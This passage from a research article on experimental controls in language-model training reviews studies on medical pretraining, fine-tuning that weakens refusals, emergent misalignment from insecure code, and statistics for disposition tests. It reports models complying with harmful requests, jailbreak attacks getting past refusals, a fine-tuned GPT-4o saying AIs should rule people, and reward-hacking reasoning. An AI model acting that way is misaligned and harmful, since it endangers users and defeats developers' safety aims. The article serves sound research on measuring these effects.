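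These results overturn most claims that medical training helps when users simply prompt the model, but they don't show that it never helps. More than half of the medical-knowledge comparisons without worked examples were ties, and some test sets are small enough to hide a modest difference. One model, BioMistral, won more often than it lost on knowledge questions both with and without worked examples. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test, the medical models won 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons, lost none and gained 1.6 points on average.

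The cause of that remaining 1.6-point gain is untested, because the general models were not trained on an equal amount of nonmedical text. The larger, overturned gains came mainly from unequal prompts and chance, which a control corpus cannot fix. Researchers studying dispositions with a perfectly matched corpus would make the same mistake if they adjusted the test wording to suit the intervention arm and then used that wording for the control.

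Some medical models may also have scored higher because they learned the answer format. Clinical Camel and Med42-v1, two medical versions of Llama 2, improved by around 20 points on several tests that use full clinical notes. Both were trained partly on conversations, whereas the original Llama 2 was not trained to follow instructions and may not reliably give a usable answer. Jeong and colleagues warn that this difference may exaggerate the improvement. The same problem affected Baines and colleagues' comparison before their models had learned the answer format. How much of the 20 points came from medical content is untested. A control trained on conversations about other subjects would help separate the effect of medical content from the effect of format.

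### German text or medical text?

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, included a matched control for one of their three models. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on German medical web pages and another, with the same settings, on an equally large random sample of German web pages. Their classifier labelled only 0.89% of the documents in the random sample as medical. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on German versions of four tests.

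| Test | No further training | Random German text | German medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 54.1 | 56.3 | 62.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| College medicine | 63.0 | 61.9 | 68.2 |
| Medical exam questions | 50.2 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Average | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.9 |

The medical model improved by 5.8 points on average and the model trained on random text improved by 2.6, which leaves 3.2 points attributable to medical content. Without the random-text control, the researchers could have credited all 5.8 points to the medical text. They attribute the improvement after random text to the quality of the web collection and the general benefit of training on German. The medical models also beat their original versions on general tests outside medicine, which is consistent with that explanation.

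The results behind this average differ widely between tests. On clinical knowledge, random German text produced 6.4 of the 7.5 points gained. On the exam questions, random text did slightly better than medical text, though the gap is well within the margin of error.

The higher average seems to support medical text less clearly than the researchers believe. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 3.2-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 if the errors were independent. Both models answered the same questions, which may make the true uncertainty smaller, but each kind of training was run only once. After the researchers blended each trained model with the original to restore its ability to follow instructions, the medical model's advantage was 2.3 points.

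The other two models had no random-text control. After training on the medical pages, Mistral-7B improved by 6.6 points and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model by 1.6. Medical content may explain much of either gain, but this is untested. Subtracting Qwen's 2.6 points from their scores would be unreliable because the models may have already learned different amounts of German.

In a later study, the same group found that a judge model's preferences can reflect style rather than knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and had a judge model compare the trained model's written answers with the original model's.

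The judge's preferences reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice accuracy took 3.5 billion. Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, but ratings for factual accuracy kept improving until the end. The researchers also measured, without a judge, how far token frequencies in the answers had shifted from the original model's. This shift reached 90% of its total after 1.9 billion tokens, close to the figure for preferences. They conclude that much of the early gain in preferences came from the answers sounding more medical.

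The difference in timing is only suggestive, since just six models allowed a direct comparison and the p-value was 0.06. Still, because the researchers also tested knowledge, they could not treat a rise in preferences as proof that the models had learned more medicine. They compared the trained models with the original ones, so they did not test whether the early change in style required medical text. Ordinary German text might also have improved the answers.

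The result matters for disposition experiments that use a judge to score written answers. If dispositions change in a similar way, a model trained on a few hundred million tokens about responsible AIs may sound more responsible before it acts any differently. A topic-matched control written in the same register would remove some of this effect from the comparison, and tests that score the model's actions would be less affected by it.

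### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Drift also affects the tendency to refuse harmful requests, one of the dispositions that developers most want to preserve. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants on popular collections of harmless examples. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to rate each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

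| Assistant | Harmless examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each collection had its own system prompt. The training settings also affected refusals, even when the examples were the same. Training Llama on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened its refusals further.

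Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakens refusal. The model may forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful may conflict with refusing. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so both are untested. The harmless examples also favor compliance over refusal, because they show an assistant carrying out one request after another. Training another copy of the model on plain articles would help show whether refusal weakens without examples of compliance.

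Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an assistant on medical questions and answers, and the assistant's harmfulness rate rises by 15 points. The medical content may have contributed nothing, because general-purpose examples raised Llama's rate by 12 to 19 points. Attributing a loss of safety to a corpus's specialized content would require a comparison with the same number of general examples, in the same format and with the same settings.

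In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six question-and-answer datasets, which differed greatly in size. They then measured how often three automated attacks, which search for prompts that get past a model's refusals, produced harmful replies.

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success | Change from original model | Difference from harmless examples |
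|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | | |
| Harmless examples (Alpaca) | 20.4% | +1.6 | |
| Engineering | 20.0% | +1.2 | -0.4 |
| Legal | 21.7% | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Harmful examples, first set | 42.5% | +23.7 | +22.1 |
| Harmful examples, second set | 61.7% | +42.9 | +41.3 |

Pandey and colleagues compare the legal and cybersecurity models with the original and report increased vulnerability. But in their own control, training on harmless examples was also followed by more than half of the 2.9-point rise in attack success, so we can't infer that legal or cybersecurity content caused all of it. The remaining 1.3 points are too small to interpret. The published percentages fit a test of 80 prompts, or 240 trials across the three attacks. If so, attacks succeeded 52 times against the legal model, 49 times against the harmless-example model and 45 times against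 the original.

The harmless set has 6.6 million tokens and the legal set only about 30,000. The researchers stopped each run when its loss reached the same level, which makes the runs more comparable but doesn't equalize the number of training steps. If the harmless run was longer, its model may have drifted more, hiding part of the legal data's effect. The claim that harmful examples weaken refusals is much better supported, because the two harmful sets raised the success rate by at least 22 points more than the harmless one.

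The researchers also link vulnerability to features of the datasets, including the toxicity of the prompts and the variety of words in the replies. They support this with a statistical model of cause and effect, but no arm changes one feature while keeping the others the same. The harmful sets differ from the others in several ways, so the experiment doesn't test whether a particular feature causes vulnerability.

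### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a matched control supported the claim that the training content caused the effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. When the model was then sampled on a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said, for example, that AIs should rule over people. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers.

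Another copy of the model, trained on 6,000 examples of secure code, gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. This control was needed because the results on harmless examples and refusals left open whether fine-tuning on any 6,000 coding examples would have the same effect. The secure examples had a similar subject, format and amount of training, so those factors cannot explain the 20% rate.

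In a further control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as a computer-security class. The model trained on these examples also gave almost no misaligned answers. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to users who had not asked for it.

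## Calculating and reporting the content effect

The models trained on insecure and secure code differed by about 20 points, so subtracting one score from the other was enough. Many content effects are only a few points, small enough that a model that has become worse at the test, or a training run that happened to go badly, can produce the whole difference or hide a real one.

### Lost competence on a two-option test

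A model may understand some of the questions in a two-option test and guess on the rest. If the researchers put every question in both orders, the guesses land on the misaligned option about half the time, which gives

observed misaligned rate = c × p + (1 - c) × 0.5

Here c is the share of questions that the model answers on their meaning, and p is its misaligned rate on those questions.

Suppose a model gives the undesirable answer to 10% of the questions it understands (p = 0.10). If it understands 90% of the questions (c = 0.9) and guesses between two answers on the rest, the observed rate is 0.09 + 0.05, or 14%. If further training damages the model so that c falls to 0.6, the rate becomes 0.06 + 0.20, or 26%. The rate rises by 12 points even though the model's choices on questions it understands haven't changed. For a model with p = 0.90, the same damage lowers the rate from 86% to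 74%, which looks like an improvement.

Comparing two arms removes this error only if c is equal in both. Even then, the observed gap in rates is c times the true gap, so equal damage can't create a content effect but makes a real one look smaller. If c is 0.6, for example, true rates of 10% and 30% appear 12 points apart instead of 20.

The formula also sets a minimum for a model's competence, because p can't go below 0 or above 1. The aligned continued-pretraining arm of Tice and colleagues had an observed rate of 0.9%, so it must have answered at least 98.2% of the questions based on their meaning. The minimum is only 47% for the misaligned arm, which had an observed rate of 73.5%, and 10.6% for the untouched checkpoint, which had a rate of 44.7%. The checkpoint might have understood every question and had a true rate of 44.7%, or understood half of them and had a true rate of 39.4%.

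All this assumes that a guessing model has no preference between the two options. If the misaligned options tend to be longer and the model favors long answers, it will pick them more than 50% of the time when guessing. Researchers can test for such a preference by showing the model the options without the scenario.

### Checks on competence

To estimate c, researchers can add easy questions in the same format, such as which of two objects is a fruit. If a model answers a share c of these correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is a = c + (1 - c)/2, so c = 2a - 1. Accuracy of 95% implies a c of 0.9, and 80% implies 0.6. The estimate is probably too high because the scenarios are harder than these questions, but a large difference in estimates between the arms would still be a clear warning.

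The two answer orders provide a second estimate of c without further model runs. Let s be the share of questions on which the model picks the same option in both orders. If the model guesses by position, its guesses always change with the order, so c equals s. If it guesses at random, half of its guesses match by chance, so c equals 2s - 1. A model that picks the same option in both orders on 80% of questions therefore has a c between 0.6 and 0.8.

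General capability tests are a cruder check. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' baseline scored 66% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, while the models trained on aligned or misaligned documents throughout scored 55% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the aligned model's misaligned rate of 13.2% implies that it answered at least 74% of the article questions based on their meaning, so a capability score can't substitute for c on a different test. Capability scores are more useful for comparing arms. The two continued-pretraining arms, for example, both scored 63%.

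Tests with written answers have a similar problem when a model doesn't finish or uses the wrong format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. One of them, a version of Qwen, seemed to have become worse at mathematics, scoring 83.3% against the original model's 92.9%. Nearly all of the loss came from missing answer lines, since the scores were 95.8% and 96.0% among answers that ended with the requested line.

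Common-sense accuracy dropped 3 points in all 12 fine-tuned models, which looked like forgetting. When the same questions were asked in a more restricted answer format, accuracy rose 1.7 points instead. Repeating the training didn't guard against this error because every run used the same flawed test.

Leaving out unreadable answers can bias the result, since a model may produce them mostly on the hardest questions. Reporting the range of possible rates is safer. If 20% of answers are unreadable and 10% of the rest are misaligned, the overall rate lies between 8% (if none of the unreadable answers would have been misaligned) and 28% (if all of them would have been).

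When a judge model scores the answers, its threshold for misalignment also affects the reported rates. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) plots the coherence of answers alongside their misalignment and varies the judge's threshold from 50 to 90. The rates changed with the threshold, but the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern.

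A judge can also make mistakes in one arm that it doesn't make in the other. When the smallest model tested by Hu and colleagues recited documents, the judge counted this as reasoning about reward, and only models trained on such documents can recite them. Suppose the true rate of such reasoning is 0.5% in both arms, and the judge wrongly flags another 3% of answers in the intervention arm. The judge is then right about more than 98% of answers overall, but the 3-point content effect is entirely due to the judge's errors. People should label a random sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm each answer came from, and the researchers can then recalculate the effect from those labels.

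### A neutral arm with an unknown score

Tice and colleagues did not train a continued-pretraining arm on neutral text. Let n be the misaligned rate, in percent, that such an arm would have had on the article questions. The aligned documents then lowered the rate by n - 0.9 points, and the misaligned documents raised it by 73.5 - n points. The two effects add up to 72.6 points whatever the value of n, but the size of each depends on n.

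| Neutral score n | Effect of aligned documents | Effect of misaligned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 34.1 points | 38.5 points |
| 37.2% | 36.3 points | 36.3 points |
| 44.7%, the untouched checkpoint's score | 43.8 points | 28.8 points |

The direction of each effect is well supported, since no plausible neutral arm would score below 0.9% or above 73.5%. It is less certain which effect is larger. If continued pretraining on neutral text would have lowered the rate on the article questions by more than 7.5 points, the misaligned documents had the larger effect. On the held-out questions, the threshold is 5.35 points. After post-training, the thresholds fall to 4.45 points on the article questions and 3.4 points on the held-out questions.

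Understanding the questions better could cause such a drop by itself. In the extreme case, suppose the untouched checkpoint based its answers on the questions' meaning only 41% of the time. Its true rate would then be about 37.2%, and a neutral arm that understood every question would have scored the same.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the missing arm. In percentage points, a fall from 10% to 1% is smaller than a fall from 50% to 40%, although the first removes nine tenths of the misaligned choices. Many statisticians would instead use log-odds, ln(rate ÷ (1 - rate)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With n at 44.7%, the aligned documents changed the log-odds by 4.49 and the misaligned ones by 1.23. The misaligned documents would have the larger effect only if n were below 13.7%, so on this scale the aligned documents almost certainly had the larger effect.

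Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many bad choices the documents would prevent, while log-odds suit a comparison between arms that start from very different rates. Researchers who claim that one corpus has a larger effect than another should choose a scale before they see the scores, or show that the claim holds on both.

### What an error bar covers

An error bar describes only the kind of variation that the researchers sampled. Each row of the table is something they can repeat.

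| What they repeat | What the spread covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Which scenarios happened to be in the test | Wording, training, documents |
| Prompt formats | Wording and answer order | Training, documents |
| Answers from one trained model | Chance in writing each reply | Training, documents |
| Training seeds | Data order and other randomness in training | Which documents were in the corpus |
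| Control-corpus samples | Which pages or generated documents the control happened to contain | Whether this kind of control was the right one |

The error bars in Tice and colleagues' tables are standard errors over their eight prompt formats, 2 points for the untouched checkpoint. All eight scores come from the same trained model, so an unlucky data order that raised the model's misaligned rate by 5 points would raise all eight together without widening the error bar.

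For an arm with K corpus samples, R training runs on each, J prompt formats and Q questions, the uncertainty is roughly

variance of the score = corpus variance/K + seed variance/(K × R) + prompt variance/J + question variance/Q

With one corpus and one run, adding prompts and questions doesn't reduce the first two terms. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. Combined with the 2-point prompt error, this gives a standard error of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points, before counting the corpus and the questions. Using 100 prompt formats instead of eight would only reduce it to about 4.

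Drawing more answers from one model has the same limit. *SHARD* (2026), a study of a method for making assistants safe and helpful, generated each reply five times from a fixed model because it lacked the compute to retrain its models with several seeds. The paper says this does not replace retraining.

Even real repeats can capture less variation than they appear to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images, the seed changed the starting weights but was not passed to the data shuffler, so all three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. The paper reports this and treats its spread across runs as a lower bound. The same bug would be worse in continued pretraining, where all runs start from the same checkpoint. With the data order also fixed, runs with different seeds might produce nearly identical models.

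### How much seeds matter

Tice and colleagues justify running no repeats by citing evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. Part of that evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten 410-million-weight models, whose loss spiked during training.

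The individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement between seeds, measured by a statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers, settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, that means two models agree on about five questions in eight. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. A test of AI dispositions is more like a bias test than a science exam, so it may have the same weakness. The study therefore does little to justify relying on a single run.

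Results also vary between seeds in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and that much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed. One common-sense benchmark and perplexity on Wikipedia were fairly stable, so the amount of variation depends on the measure.

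Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the same contrast in a fine-tuning experiment on a model with about 35 billion weights. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or training recipe effect they had measured from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The usual error bar for a 1,000-question test, 3.4 points either way, would not have revealed this variation. All three models still reasoned in Greek almost always.

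They then calculated how many runs per arm it takes to detect a difference Δ at the 5% significance level with a 90% chance of success, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds:

runs per arm ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

With a σ of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point effect takes about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes about 40. That σ is uncertain, since three runs are compatible with any value from 2.3 to 27.7 points. By the same formula, detecting a content effect of 9 points would take five or six runs per arm. One run per arm would usually be enough to detect an effect of 40 points or more.

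*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates the sources of variation in one disposition, how often a model fails to refuse harmful requests, across 150 small models. The experiment used 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each, and applied the same safety training to each run with two different seeds. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, and the rest came from the pretraining run (32%) and the safety-training seed (19%). The intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the dataset), and the shares would change with a different set of datasets.

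In continued pretraining, every arm starts from the same pretraining run, so variation between pretraining runs can't make the arms differ. Using a single run does limit how far the result generalizes, because another checkpoint trained on the same data might respond differently to the same documents. The post-training seed can make the arms differ, and repeating post-training with different seeds is often practical.

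Continued pretraining starts from fixed weights, but the data order is still random, and that alone may produce most of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) analyzed some of the PolyPythias models and found signs that data order might matter slightly more than the starting weights.

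### Another sample of the control

A control corpus is one of many samples that the same pipeline could have produced. If one sample happens to include several gardening blogs about robot mowers, the control score may shift, and retraining on that sample will repeat the shift.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured how much the random selection of training text affects benchmark scores by varying it separately from the training seed. Scores varied across selections with a standard deviation of at most 0.56 points, about as much as they varied across seeds. In one of the larger models, the standard deviation was 0.45 points across selections and 0.09 across seeds, though each figure comes from only three runs. The selections were large random samples of web pages. A generated corpus depends on a limited set of ideas, so two generated corpora might differ more from each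 other than these samples did.

A group that has the compute for three control runs should therefore train each on a fresh sample with a different seed, instead of training three times on one sample. The spread across runs then includes variation from both the sample and the seed, although the group can't separate their effects.

### From paired runs to an interval

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares its arms within each seed and reports the paired differences. The same method suits a continued-pretraining experiment in which both arms of a pair share a seed and have the same replay documents in the same positions, because any effect the shared order has on both models cancels out of the difference.

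These invented misalignment rates have the same averages as the example of web text and stories about well-behaved AIs, 34% and 25%.

| Seed | Control arm | Intervention arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% | -7 |
| 2 | 35% | 25% | -10 |
| 3 | 37% | 27% | -10 |
| 4 | 34% | 25% | -9 |

The content effect is the average difference, -9 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the standard error is 1.4/√4, or 0.7. With four pairs, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from about -11 to -7. If the group ignored the pairing, the interval would run from about -13 to -5. Pairing narrows the interval only if the two scores in a pair rise and fall together, and can widen it if they don't.

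Scores can also change from one saved checkpoint to the next. To reduce this noise, *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before it compares seeds. In a controlled comparison, both arms should use checkpoints from the same training steps.

### No significant difference

A non-significant difference means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one, especially after two or three runs. Parra compared models trained on intact stories with models trained on relabelled ones and found a p-value of 0.12. He warned that "a comparable endpoint is not an equivalence test". With three seeds per version, the result doesn't rule out a difference twice as large as the one he observed.

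To support a claim that two arms are equal, researchers need a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference between the arms. If the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margins, they can conclude that the arms are equivalent within that margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a difference above the positive margin and one against a difference below the negative margin.

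Suppose the group in the shutdown case wants to show that ordinary web text is as good a control as unrelated synthetic documents. Its content effect is about 20 points, and it sets the equivalence margin at 3 points because an error of that size would not change any conclusion. Three runs of each control give average STOP rates of 32% and 36%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference is about -3 to 11, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant. The 90% interval is about -1 to 9, which extends well beyond 3, so the group can't conclude that the controls are equivalent either.

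Showing that two controls have equal effects to within a small margin takes many runs. If the effects were identical, the group would need about 18 runs of each control for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 3-point margin, but only five or six with a 6-point margin. The group should record the margin before training so that they aren't tempted to widen it after seeing the result. They should base it on the size of error that would matter, not on the noise between runs, because otherwise a noisier experiment would get an easier test.

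Arms that match on one measure can still differ on another. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit, their charter model then rarely followed the charter when assigning ships. But in conversation it still showed about as much knowledge of the charter as the version trained without those examples, and endorsed it at about the same rate. A researcher with only the chat results could have called the two versions equivalent.

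### Before and after the same post-training

Post-training has to be identical in every arm, down to the order of the examples and the number of steps. If a group tunes it separately for each arm, or stops each arm when it seems good enough, the difference between the finished assistants can no longer be attributed to the documents alone.

Researchers should measure the arms both before and after post-training. If the final effect is small, the earlier measurement helps show whether the documents never changed the model or post-training erased the change. The later measurement is needed because a large early effect might exist only in a base model that nobody would release. Some effects also appear only after further training, as happened when Hu and colleagues rewarded hacking in models that had seemed alike.

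Comparing one arm's raw scores before and after post-training is risky because the test often changes too. Tice and colleagues' questions for base models begin by telling the model it is an AI, but their standard questions for post-trained models don't. The aligned arm's rise from 0.9% to 15.2% therefore combines a change in the model with a change in the prompt. The prompt explains little of this rise, since the rate was still 14.4% when Tice and colleagues added a system prompt saying the model was an AI assistant.

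The baseline was more sensitive to the system prompt. Its rate was 34.9% with no prompt, 41.0% when the prompt called it an AI assistant, and 33.5% when the prompt also called it helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between the baseline and the aligned arm ranged from 19.7 to 26.6 percentage points across the prompts tested. The safest procedure is to calculate the difference between arms at each stage, using identical prompts within that stage, and then compare the differences.

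### What a paper should report

A reader can check a paper for the following, of which the control arm and the number of runs matter most:

- the scores of the untouched checkpoint, the control arm and the intervention arm on every test, as well as the differences between them
- a description of the control text, with samples, and the reason for choosing it
- the number of tokens and steps, the learning-rate schedule and the replay share in each arm
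- results of checks on the two corpora for length, style, topic words and hidden messages
- accuracy on easy questions in the test format, agreement between answer orders and the share of unreadable answers, separately for each arm
- the judge's error rate in each arm, based on people who didn't know which arm they were labelling
- how many corpus samples, training runs and post-training runs each arm had, and what the seed changed
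- an interval for the content effect, with a statement of which kinds of variation it covers
- for any claim that two arms are equal, the margin and the date on which the researchers set it
- scores before and after identical post-training, with the exact prompts
- every arm that the researchers trained, including any that they left out of the main results
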